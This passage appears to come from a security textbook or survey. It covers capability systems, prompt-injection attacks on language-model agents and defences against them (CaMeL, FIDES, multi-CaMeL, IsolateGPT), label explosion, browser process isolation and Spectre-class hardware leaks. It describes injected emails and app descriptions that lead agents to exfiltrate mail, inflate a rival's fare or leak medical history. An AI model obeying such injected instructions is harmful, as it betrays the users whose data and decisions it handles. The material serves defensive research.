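Alice can revoke a program's access to a file if she granted it through a caretaker, which forwards the program's requests until she disables it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) therefore rejects as a myth the long-standing objection that nobody can take a capability back once a program has it. Karp and Miller (2026), in *Comparing capability systems*, note that caretakers are an option in any capability system. However, Alice has to anticipate that she may want the file back, and every request takes an extra step.

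Another objection is that capability systems can't confine a hostile program, because it could pass an accomplice the capability for a secret file. But in a pure capability system, the program also needs a capability to reach the accomplice. If it starts without one, it can't pass the accomplice anything except information through a covert channel. Shapiro's EROS, an operating system built entirely on capabilities, had a verified confinement mechanism, although he said that the implementation was not verified and would not be. Earlier theorists had claimed to prove that capability systems could not enforce revocation or confinement. Miller and Shapiro replied in *Paradigm Regained* that these analyses considered only the arrangement of access rights and left out programs such as caretakers, whose behaviour also limits access.

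The usability objection is harder to dismiss. An administrator can see who can read the payroll file by checking its access list, but capabilities to the file could be scattered among many programs. Most existing software is also written to open files by name. Gutmann (2015) complained on a cryptography mailing list that anyone can "demolish" a myth with carefully picked examples and solutions that don't have to work in practice. Hardy reported that capability systems were fast and usually smaller than the alternatives because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms, but he was the senior architect at the company behind one such system, KeyKOS. Mainstream desktop systems kept their access lists, which partly supports Gutmann's complaint. Capabilities have done better in systems whose designers decide in advance what each component needs, and seL4 uses them to control all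 access.

### The mail agent as a confused deputy

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. The agent's token lets it read every message in her account and write to anyone. One email contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this example. If the model follows the instruction, the mail server sends the message because the request is well formed and the token is valid.

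The token corresponds to the compiler's licence, and the outside address to (SYSX)BILL. The agent is more exposed than the compiler was. The compiler's code fixed what it would do, and outsiders supplied only a file name, but text in an email may change which operation the agent performs. Running the agent in a separate process wouldn't prevent this, because the process must be able to send mail. Training the model to ignore instructions in documents makes the attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out.

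Hardy's remedy solves part of the problem. The software that receives the user's request could give the agent a capability to send one message to the manager, and no other way to send mail. The attacker then couldn't make the agent send mail to the outside address. But the agent could still put the wrong content into the message to the manager, such as a confidential contract. Other requests don't name a recipient. If the user asks the agent to reply to whoever enquired about an invoice, the agent has to find the address in the mail. Whether it should send the message then depends on where the address and the content came from. Information-flow control tracks this by labelling data with its origin and permitted readers, and checking the labels wherever the data goes.

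### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", although its "capabilities" are labels on data, not tokens that grant access. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe three main components:

- The *planner* is a language model that sees the user's request but no untrusted data. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
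- The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and extracts structured information from it, such as a name or a date. It has no tools.
- The *interpreter* is ordinary software that runs the program and calls the tools. It labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and before each tool call it runs a policy function that allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the user says, "Send Bob the minutes of Monday's meeting. His new address is in his last email." The planner might write:

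```
minutes = find_file("minutes, Monday")
mail    = latest_mail(sender="Bob")
address = quarantined_model("Extract Bob's new address", mail)
send_mail(to=address, body=minutes)
```

The planner writes these four lines before anything opens the email, so an injected instruction can't add a fifth. But it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The interpreter has recorded that `address` came from an email, and that only the people at the meeting may read `minutes`. When the program reaches the last line, the policy compares the address with the permitted readers, finds no match and refuses the call. Separating the two models would not have been enough to stop this attack, because it changes a value inside a legitimate plan.

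*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses this design in a small formal language and proves a noninterference theorem, which limits how untrusted data can affect trusted results. In its mail example, an injected prompt can't change the subject or body, and the recipient's address keeps its "untrusted" label after the quarantined model extracts it.

CaMeL's interpreter resembles Anderson's reference monitor, since every tool call passes through it and neither model can alter it. The guarantee still depends on the policies and labels, and on the user's request being honest. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from a security company, points out that an attacker may persuade a user to paste in a malicious prompt. It also describes leaks through a program's behaviour. If a program fetches a web page a secret number of times, the page's owner can learn the number from the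 access log.

Planning before reading makes some tasks harder. The planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so developers must document the exact format of every result. It also can't revise its plan when a document contains something unexpected. Researchers usually measure the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, plus a set of injection attacks. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's original completion rate there as 67%.

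Weaker models do much worse with CaMeL. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Without any attack, CaMeL completed 24.9% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for an undefended agent, and used more than three times as many tokens. With one model, 68% of runs produced no working program. CaMeL still let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks, 17 of them with a single model.

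Their alternative, CapLite, is close to Hardy's solution. The model commits to its actions before reading any tool results. Ordinary code then allows an action only if the user's request contains every value that determines whom or what the action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. When an address appears only in an email, CapLite has to ask the user. No attack succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. But it completed only 28.1% of tasks, mostly because small models planned badly. It also doesn't restrict the content of messages.

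### FIDES: read what is safe to read

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES for agents that choose each step after seeing the result of the last. Every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. Ordinary software outside the model checks two main rules before a tool call:

- An action with consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it.
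- Data may leave only through a channel whose recipients are all permitted readers.

Under the first rule, an ordinary agent can no longer send anything once it has read an untrusted email, because everything in its context window then counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding data that would make the context's label more restrictive. It stores the email's text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to a tool, or ask a quarantined model to summarise it into another variable.

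Sometimes the next step depends on text hidden from the planner. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to answering "true" or "false" and then show the planner the answer. If it is "true", a second query extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without seeing its contents. A policy can accept a true-or-false answer from an untrusted source because one bit is too small to contain new instructions, but the attacker may still be able to control whether the event is created.

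Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, excluding cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. But Costa and colleagues had marked every field that the benchmark's attacks targeted as untrusted, so the result mainly confirms that enforcement works when the labels are right. In real use, someone has to label data without knowing where the attacks will be.

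Their completion rates with GPT-4o, without attacks, show what the policies cost:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies | FIDES, policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Under the same policies, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent, and 16 more with o1, a stronger reasoning model. FIDES fails some tasks by design. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how an injection works, so FIDES blocks most of them.

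FIDES became an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework in May 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's blog post *Information-flow control* describes a prototype for GitHub's coding assistant and an attack it prevents. In the attack, a stranger opens an issue in a public repository, asking for information from a private repository to be posted as a comment. The issue is labeled "untrusted" and the private files are labeled "private". If an agent has read both, a policy stops it from posting in public. An agent that works only on public or only on private repositories can continue without interruption.

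### Extensions in 2026

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, and its guarantee can fail when agents give each other work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. An orchestrator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it and told a notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to send a copy to an outside email address. The first two agents treated the instruction as data, and their plans didn't change. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planner read that message as a request from its user and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system with more than one agent and an untrusted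 tool is vulnerable to it.

Multi-CaMeL splits each call between agents into instructions and data. The receiving planner reads the instructions, which can't include anything derived from a tool. It can't see the data, which keeps its labels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so the benchmark's fixed attacks are a weak test of the strongest models. The argument for enforcement is that it also protects against attacks nobody has written yet.

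The loss in task completion is also shrinking as models improve. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 0.85 points for those two.

Other extensions address narrower gaps. FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but an observer can also learn something from which tools an agent calls. If an agent sends a message only when a confidential email contains "yes", the message reveals the answer whatever its wording. *SPA* (2026), designed for agents that keep data between requests, gives every step inside a branch or loop the label of the data that controls that branch or loop. *APPA* (2026) accommodates tools that nobody has labelled yet. CaMeLoT checks a plan before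 any tool runs, so it can enforce rules about the whole sequence, such as requiring someone's approval before a computer is isolated. It can send a rejected plan back to the planner for repair.

### Label explosion

All these systems need a rule for labelling what a model writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, says that for now the only safe assumption is that an output carries the union of its inputs' labels. For an output y that a model produces from inputs x₁ to xₙ, the sources combine by union and the permitted readers by intersection:

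sources(y) = sources(x₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ)

readers(y) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

The output is untrusted if any input is. To see the effect, extend an example from Microsoft's post. Alex's agent has three items in its context window:

| Source | Permitted readers | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's email with the quarterly sales figures | Alex, Priya | Trusted |
| Marco's email asking when Alex will arrive | Alex, Marco | Trusted |
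| A public train timetable | Everyone | Untrusted |

Alex asks the agent to answer Marco, and it writes, "My train gets in at 12:40." The sentence uses only Marco's question and the timetable, so Marco could safely read it. But under the rule, all three items count as sources. The permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} ∩ everyone, which leaves only Alex, and the timetable makes the sentence untrusted. The policy therefore blocks a harmless reply. The reply also stays in the context window and passes its labels to whatever the agent writes next. After enough steps, every output has every label and hardly anyone may read it, so the labels no longer distinguish safe messages from dangerous ones. This problem is called label explosion, or label creep in the older literature.

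An ordinary program has less of this problem because its code shows which variables go into each result. A language model processes its whole context together, and an observer can't tell from the reply whether Priya's figures affected it. One solution is to give each model call less context. If a quarantined model had received only Marco's email and the timetable, Marco would have been allowed to read its answer.

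Dividing the work among several agents applies the same idea to a whole system. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with tasks of up to 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data. Using more agents reduced the share of calls that carried a sensitive label, and so did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents. Direct connections worked better than routing everything through a central agent, because an agent that relays sensitive data takes on the data's label. But connecting every pair of agents means the number of connections grows with the square of the number of agents, and someone has to monitor each one. Even the ideal arrangement didn't stop labels from spreading. The simulation ran no language models, so it shows how the labeling rule behaves but not how much real work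 it would block.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to make the labels more precise. One is to record how much information an output contains about each source, instead of only whether it contains any. Another is to remove or change an input and see whether the agent's actions change. The third is to trace the computation inside the network and derive from it a simpler algorithm that ordinary information-flow control could analyse.

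Each has a weakness. A small amount of information can be the whole secret, such as whether a board approved a merger. Removing an input to test whether the model used it can mislead when the same fact appears twice, because the model can still use the other copy. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, on duplicated content, removal scored between 54.0 and 68.8 at telling used inputs from unused ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

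The tool Sightline is a partial test of looking inside the model. It reads the attention weights, which control how much each position in the text draws on every other. The Sightline paper proves that, to a first approximation, an input can affect a transformer's output only through attention, but also that weak attention to an input doesn't rule out an effect. Sightline therefore has to learn from labelled examples which attention patterns matter. When set to miss about 1% of real flows, it removed between 44% and 66% of the false ones, depending on the model. In an agent with information-flow control, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the integrity policy.

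That would make the labels much more useful, but the 1% is an average over calls like the ones used for calibration. An attacker would search for inputs that influence the model without Sightline detecting them. I would use it to reduce false alarms about confidentiality before relying on it to stop prompt injection.

Some messages will need an exception even with precise labels. Declassification releases particular sensitive data, and endorsement lets a system treat particular untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. *Agent libOS* (2026) makes each release valid once, for one sender, destination and exact content. Under a sample policy from Microsoft, the system can send a message to people outside the permitted readers without asking the user only if no untrusted data influenced the request. Otherwise it asks the user and lists who would gain access. Alex would see that Marco was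 about to receive a sentence labelled with Priya's email, read the sentence and approve it. This works if such questions are rare, but label explosion makes them common, and Costa and colleagues warn that frequent confirmation requests wear people out.

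## Chrome's separate processes and the leaks through shared hardware

Capabilities and labels only help if components have no other way to reach each other's data. Browser makers' attempts to ensure this are well documented. They have to isolate code that may be hostile, because opening a web page usually runs whatever program its owner put there. They moved from one process to two kinds of process, and then to separate processes for separate sites. By the second move, researchers had shown that processors themselves leak data between programs.

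### Chromium's two kinds of process

In 2008, Internet Explorer 7, Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1 each ran as a single process, a design that went back to the Mosaic browser of 1993. A crash in one page closed all the others. An attacker who found a serious bug in the image decoder could often do anything the user could, such as reading files or installing software.

Google released Chrome that year with a different structure. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes Chromium, the open-source project behind it. A *rendering engine* reads a page, runs its scripts and produces a picture of it. A *browser kernel*, which is an ordinary process despite its name, handles the network, the screen, saved passwords and the user's files. Chromium ran roughly one rendering engine per tab, each in a sandbox. On Windows, the sandboxed process had a security token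 that failed almost every permission check, so it had to go through the browser kernel for nearly anything outside its own memory.

Code that parses complicated formats had caused many past flaws, so the designers put most of it in the sandbox, even where this was awkward. To show a site's small icon, the browser kernel downloads the image, passes it to a rendering engine without decoding it, and gets back a plain grid of pixels. File uploads work much like the capabilities that Hardy wanted for the Tymshare compiler. The browser kernel displays the file picker, and the user's choice gives the requesting rendering engine permission to upload only the chosen file.

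To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues took the 129 vulnerabilities that the makers of the three older browsers had patched in the year to July 2008 and worked out which part of Chromium each would have been in. Of these, 87 (67%) would have been in the sandboxed rendering engine. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 (70%) would have been in the rendering engine and 11 in the browser kernel. They could not classify the other five.

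Like Biggs and colleagues' count of Linux flaws, this is a judgement about other people's software by people who worked on the alternative. It is somewhat firmer, because Chromium actually existed and it was usually obvious which part a flaw belonged to. More sandboxing would not have helped with 8 of the 11 flaws in the browser kernel, because in those the browser passed badly checked input to a system call it had to make anyway.

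The design did not protect sites from each other. An attacker who took over a rendering engine could read every saved password and get the cookies that keep users logged in, for every site. Barth and colleagues accepted this because web pages routinely include material from other sites, and stricter research browsers had failed to display many existing pages. Before Chrome's first beta release, they found a bug that let a malicious page pull the contents of another address into itself. The browser kernel refused such requests for files on the user's disk but fetched pages from other web sites.

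### Bernstein's objection to least privilege

A year earlier, Daniel Bernstein had argued in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007) that this kind of protection was a distraction. He had written qmail, a program that delivers email, because he was tired of the security holes in Sendmail. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to find a security hole in qmail. Ten years later nobody had collected, although one unchecked counter was nearly such a hole. He had divided qmail among processes with separate user accounts and presented this in the documentation as a security feature. But he concluded that minimising privilege had not helped at all, and that qmail was secure because it had little code and very few bugs.

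An attacker who takes over the qmail process that sends outgoing messages can't touch the system's own files, but can read and alter all the mail that leaves the machine. That is a disaster for users, and somebody has to fix the bug whether or not the process is confined. Bernstein made the same point about the part of the Netscape browser that looked up website addresses. Researchers had barred it from the disk, but a bug could still let an attacker redirect the user's connections.

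He proposed minimising *trusted code* instead. He counts code as untrusted only if it cannot violate the user's security requirements, whatever it does. His example is a program that converts a JPEG picture into a bitmap, run in a process that can only read one picture, write one bitmap and use a limited amount of memory. An attacker who takes over the program can make it produce any bitmap, but the attacker supplied the picture and could have chosen its contents anyway, so a bug in the converter is no longer a security problem.

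This works because all the data comes from one source. If a program handles data from several sources, data from one may corrupt data from another, and the operating system can't prevent this because it happens inside a single process. Bernstein's examples were messages in a mail reader and pages in a browser. It is also useful to check whether an AI service handles data from more than one source. If a service summarises one document and keeps nothing from it afterwards, a hostile document can spoil only its own summary, provided that whatever reads the summary trusts it no more than the document. If a service reads a whole inbox at once, one hostile message may corrupt how it handles the others.

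### What separation did for OpenSSH

OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, is good evidence against the claim that minimising privilege is a distraction. Its server needs full administrative rights for a few operations, such as checking passwords. It used to run all its code with those rights, so a bug in handling network packets could give a stranger control of the machine.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they divided the OpenSSH server. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts an unprivileged child process, which handles all the network traffic. Before login, the child can access only an empty directory in the file system. It sends the monitor a request when it needs a privileged operation. The monitor accepts only a few kinds of request, which depend on how far the login has progressed,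 and shuts down if it receives an invalid one. The child can request a signature made with the server's private key, but it never receives the key.

About two-thirds of the code then ran without special privileges. Provos and colleagues identified three earlier flaws that the separation would have contained, including one in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. Two more flaws came to light after they had built the new version, and the separation contained those as well. These two are better evidence than the earlier three because the design couldn't have been fitted to unknown flaws. The average login time rose from 0.775 to 0.777 seconds. OpenSSH later made the separation mandatory.

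Bernstein is right that someone still had to fix all five bugs, but every large program contains undiscovered bugs, and the damage they can do in the meantime matters. OpenSSH also comes close to passing his stricter test. Before login, each child serves a single stranger, who gains little by taking it over except the ability to use up resources or open network connections from the server. After login, the child has only the privileges of the user it serves. The remaining third of the code, which includes the monitor, still has to be correct.

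His objection does hold for the Chromium of 2008. A rendering engine could contain pages from several sites and request data from any of them, so the sandbox protected the user's disk but not their webmail or online bank account.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Bernstein's JPEG example assumed that the processor does not leak secrets from one process to another, an assumption he called "debatable". In January 2018, two papers showed that common processors did leak secrets this way.

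Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. If a program's next step depends on that value, the processor predicts the outcome, saves a copy of its registers and carries on. This is called *speculative execution*. If the prediction is wrong, the processor restores the registers and discards the results, so the program behaves as if the extra work had never happened. But data fetched during that work stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Reading from the cache is faster than reading from main memory, so another program that shares the cache can learn something about its contents by timing its own reads. If the discarded work used a secret to determine what to fetch, those timings can reveal the secret.

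*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes how an attacker can influence the processor's guesses so that a victim program briefly performs steps it would never take in a correct run. The attacker can do this because the processor bases its guesses on what ran recently, which can include other programs. The victim reads only memory that its own page table allows it to read, so the memory-management unit does not block the read. The secret then reaches the attacker through the cache, without passing through the kernel. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated this on Intel and AMD processors and on Arm-based phone chips. They also wrote a JavaScript program that read data from the memory of the browser process running it.

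Meltdown, demonstrated on Intel processors, was more direct. For speed, operating systems mapped the kernel's memory in every process's page table and marked it off limits in user mode. On Linux and Apple's OS X, that region included all physical memory. In the earlier banking example, the hostile program's own page table would therefore have included the memory holding the password, marked off limits. When a program tried to read such an address, the affected processors raised a fault, but only after letting the next few instructions use the forbidden value. Those instructions changed the cache, and the changes remained after the fault. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, read up to 503 kilobytes per second this way, without using any software bug.

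Operating system makers responded to Meltdown by removing almost all kernel memory from the page tables that ordinary programs run with. This does not stop Spectre, because in a Spectre attack the victim program reads its own memory.

Lampson described this general kind of covert channel in 1973, but he was worried about a service that leaks on purpose. A Spectre victim can be a non-malicious program with no bug in the usual sense, so checking its code for deliberate leaks would find nothing, and a proof like seL4's would not rule out the leak.

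### One process per site

Spectre was a serious problem for browsers because it let a page read other sites' data in the same process without first finding a flaw in the browser. Browser makers first made the clocks available to web pages less precise and changed their JavaScript compilers to prevent dangerous speculative execution. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) explains why Google was not satisfied with either measure. Attackers could build their own clocks or amplify the timing differences, and the compiler changes slowed some programs by up to 15% without covering every variant of the attack. Chrome's engineers instead assumed that a page might read everything in its process, so they moved other sites' data out of it.

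Chrome's developers had started work on Site Isolation years before Spectre was disclosed, as a defence against bugs in the rendering engine. The work took five years and changed or added about 450,000 lines of code. Chrome turned on Site Isolation for all sites on desktop computers in 2018. On Android, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, version 77 applied it only to sites that users log in to. Firefox began its rollout in 2021. The Hacker News (2021) quotes Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze as saying that separating sites with the operating system's processes was the only way to provide the memory protection needed against Spectre-like attacks.

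Under Site Isolation, a rendering process holds pages from only one site, such as example.com and its subdomains. If a news page contains an advertisement from another site, the advertisement runs in a different process, and Chrome combines the two images for display. The browser process records which site each rendering process belongs to, so an attacker who takes over a rendering process can't get another site's cookies by claiming to be that site, just as an ordinary process can't impersonate another to the kernel.

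Separate processes are not enough on their own, because a page may legitimately include images and scripts from other sites. A hostile page could request the user's bank statement as if it were an image. The statement would not display, but its contents would be in the hostile page's process, where a Spectre attack could read them. Chrome therefore inspects responses before they reach the rendering process and withholds HTML, XML and JSON files from other sites. These formats often carry private data and, apart from one type of XML image that Chrome lets through, have no proper use as an image or script. Many servers label their files wrongly, so Chrome also checks the beginning of a file to confirm its type and lets the file through if the type remains unclear. Chrome blocks under 1% of responses this way, whereas relying on the labels alone would block 20% and break many sites.

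Reis and colleagues measured the cost among Windows users in October 2018:

| Measure | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Rendering processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same, going back or forward to an earlier page | 177 ms | 227 ms |

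The number of processes rose by about half, but memory use rose by only 9% to 13%, because each process had less to do. Page loads slowed by at most 2.25% overall, since Chrome starts a new process while it waits for the network and keeps a spare one ready. Going back to an earlier page slowed more, because there is often no network delay during which to start the process. Chrome also recovered some speed by removing the compiler changes, and it restored the precise clocks that some web applications needed.

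The security record is encouraging but short. In the six months before Site Isolation launched, Chrome received nine reports of bugs that let one site read another's pages. In the following six months it received two, and Site Isolation contained both. These numbers are small, and bug hunters may have turned to more promising targets.

Reis and colleagues acknowledge that Site Isolation leaves some data exposed. Images, video and scripts from other sites still enter a page's process, as do private files that Chrome can't confidently identify. Different addresses within one site can share a process. A mistake in assigning pages to processes can put an attacker's page in the same process as a victim's, and the team fixed at least one bug of this type. Other bugs let a page learn about another site from the timing of events, such as when a frame finished loading. Site Isolation also relies on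 the operating system and hardware to keep processes apart, so it can't stop a leak like Meltdown.

### Hardware leaks in 2025 and 2026

Processor makers have had years to repair these leaks, and researchers keep finding more. For *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) built a tool that runs random programs on a processor and checks whether one protected area reveals anything about another beyond the leaks already known. In 88 machine-days of testing on six Intel and AMD processors, it found four new leaks. One exposed cached memory between virtual machines, which cloud companies use to separate customers on the same computer. Another exposed the kernel's recently stored values to ordinary programs. Oleksenko and colleagues also point out that several earlier patches proved incomplete or completely ineffective.

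More leaks followed in 2026. Two MIT researchers got past Spectre defences from both Intel and AMD by exploiting the brief interval between the processor cleaning up its prediction state and using it. They read the Linux password file in 18 minutes (Bada, 2026, *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*). In September the VUSec research group disclosed another Spectre variant, which affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It targets compilers that produce code while a program runs, including those in browsers and in the operating system kernel (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). In November Google Cloud warned customers about three flaws in AMD's Turin processors that could leak data between processes in a virtual machine. Customers had to patch their operating systems and then stop and restart their machines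 (The Hacker News, 2026, *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data*).

New processor designs have the same problem if they speculate in the same way. Researchers showed that some commercial chips based on RISC-V, an open alternative to the Intel and Arm designs, are vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants. They read kernel memory on one chip at 338 bytes per second, according to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026). Leaks this slow matter most for small, valuable secrets. Copying a gigabyte would take about 34 days, but an attacker who already knew where a 32-byte encryption key was could read it in about a tenth of a second.

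A protection boundary is only as good as the list of things that components still share beneath it. Engineers can shorten that list, usually at a higher price for each step:

| Arrangement | What the components still share |
|---|---|
| Two sites in one rendering process | The process's memory, and everything in the rows below |
| Two processes on one operating system | The kernel, caches and branch predictors |
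| Two virtual machines on one computer | The software that runs them, and often caches |
| Two computers | The network and any service that both use |

Anderson's reference monitor has to check every access, but one program's effect on the speed of another program's reads never passes through the kernel. Defenders can clear the shared hardware state at each switch between programs, which takes time and protects only the state they know about, or they can avoid sharing the hardware. For example, a developer who runs an untrusted AI agent could keep the company's signing keys on a different computer and let the agent request signatures, as OpenSSH's child process does. A processor flaw on the agent's machine then can't expose the keys, although the agent could still request a signature on the wrong document.

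## Language-model agents with and without process isolation

A language-model agent usually runs as an ordinary process, so the kernel keeps it out of other programs' memory. But the kernel does not keep the agent's tools apart, because their text all goes into one context window. The software around the model has to put a tool's description in that window before the model can use the tool. The tool's output goes there too, and the model reads it all together.

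Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *ISOLATEGPT*, show how one app can interfere with another when both share a model's context window. They wrote two ride-hailing apps, Metro Hail and Quick Ride, for an assistant based on GPT-4. Such an app consists of a plain-language description and, usually, an address to which the assistant can send requests. Quick Ride's description included an instruction to add $10 to any fare from Metro Hail. When the user asked for the cheaper ride, the model followed that instruction and made Metro Hail look $10 more expensive than it was. Quick Ride did this without touching Metro Hail's code or servers. The page table stops one ordinary program from overwriting a number in another's memory, but a context window has no equivalent protection between the text of different apps.

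Honest apps can interfere with each other too. In another test, a user told a health app about her recent heart surgery and later booked a flight through a travel app. The travel app's description asked for any personal information already on record, so the assistant sent it her medical history. Wu and colleagues also installed two apps with conflicting instructions: a fiction-writing app that told the model to be imaginative and a diagnosis app that told it to be factual. When a user reported fatigue and pain, the assistant replied with a mixture of story and diagnosis.

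### IsolateGPT: one process and one model instance per app

Wu and colleagues built IsolateGPT to prevent this. It runs each app in its own process with its own instance of the model. In the prototype, the instances all used OpenAI's GPT-4 service, so the apps shared a model but not a context window. A central process called the hub connects the apps to the user and to each other, much as a kernel connects processes. The hub and the apps exchange messages through ordinary code called operators, and the models can send messages only through these operators.

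Suppose the user asks the assistant to email John the annual report from her cloud drive:

1. The hub's operator receives the request. A model in the hub, the planner, reads the request and the descriptions of the installed apps. It chooses the email app, with the drive app as a likely helper.
2. The hub starts a process for the email app and, with the user's permission, passes it the request and any stored data it needs.
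3. The email app's model works out that it needs a file it can't reach. Its operator asks the hub for that function by a general name, without learning which app provides it.
4. The hub replies with the exact formats for the request and the response, plus a temporary identifier for the other app.
5. The email app's operator sends a request in that format. The hub compares the request with its own plan and asks the user to approve it, adding a warning if the plan did not include this exchange.
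6. If the user agrees, the hub forwards the request to the drive app's process, where another operator checks the format before the model sees it. The file comes back the same way, again with the user's consent.
7. The user confirms the email before the app sends it, because nobody can undo that step.

IsolateGPT relies on Linux to enforce much of the separation. Standard Linux controls limit which system calls each process can make and how much memory and processor time it can use. An app can contact only its own internet domain.

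The fixed formats let an operator check that a date is a date or that a fare is a number, and drop malformed messages without asking the user. It can't check free text, such as the body of an email, this way because no known method reliably detects instructions hidden in ordinary language. IsolateGPT therefore relies on the user to judge free text. To ask less often, it lets the user approve an exchange once, for a session or permanently, but it doesn't allow permanent approval for irreversible actions.

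In the fare comparison, neither app needs anything from the other. The hub starts an extra process whose model has no app attached, and this model collects and compares the fares. Quick Ride's instruction affected only its own model, which had no access to Metro Hail's fare, and the user saw both fares unaltered.

### What isolation prevented and what it cost

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a similar assistant without isolation. They took 1,054 from InjecAgent, a published set of prompt-injection attacks, and added 544 that targeted the assistant's stored data. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded, and many of the others failed because GPT-4 recognised the injected instruction. About a third of attempts to steal one app's data through another succeeded, compared with about 3% of attempts on the assistant's stored data. GPT-4 is now far behind the best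 models, so these rates are mainly of historical interest, but IsolateGPT's design does not depend on them.

IsolateGPT showed a permission dialog, always with a warning, in 7.6% of cases. Attacks in these cases still needed the user's approval, whereas the 20.2% counts attacks that had already done their harm, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The instructions for reproducing the study state the assumption that users refuse whenever they see a warning. Under that assumption, none of the attacks would succeed, but up to 7.6% would if users always clicked "allow".

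That makes the user part of the trusted computing base. The study counted warnings only on attacks, and in the speed tests the software approved every request automatically. In real use, an app might do a task in a sensible way that the planner had not foreseen. The hub would warn about that too, adding to the confirmation requests that wear people out.

Other designs try to make mistakes reversible instead. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews five isolation designs, including *DeltaBox*, which can restore an agent's earlier state in a few milliseconds. Another design can undo an agent's actions in groups. These methods help with edited files, but they can't recall a sent email.

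Isolation did not make the assistant less accurate. Both versions correctly answered every request that involved one app or several independent apps, and 95% of those in which apps had to share data. IsolateGPT was slower, however:

| Type of request | Number | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apps | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
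| Several independent apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several apps that share data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

IsolateGPT's overhead was under 30% for about three-quarters of the requests. That figure makes it look slightly better than it should, because 42 of the 103 requests used no app. Requests that used several apps took about twice as long on average. In a small sample, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run.

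For requests involving several apps, more than 96% of the added time went into planning and retrieving stored data, first in the hub and then again in each app's process, because each app has its own model that must work out the situation for itself. Switching between processes takes microseconds, so the delay that kernel designers argued about for decades is negligible next to the many seconds a model needs to plan.

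### ACE: planning before any app can interfere

IsolateGPT's hub still contained a shared context window. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, point out that its planner read every app's description, and that another model in the hub read each app's output to decide what to do next. They repeated the fare comparison with hostile text in these two places and got three results:

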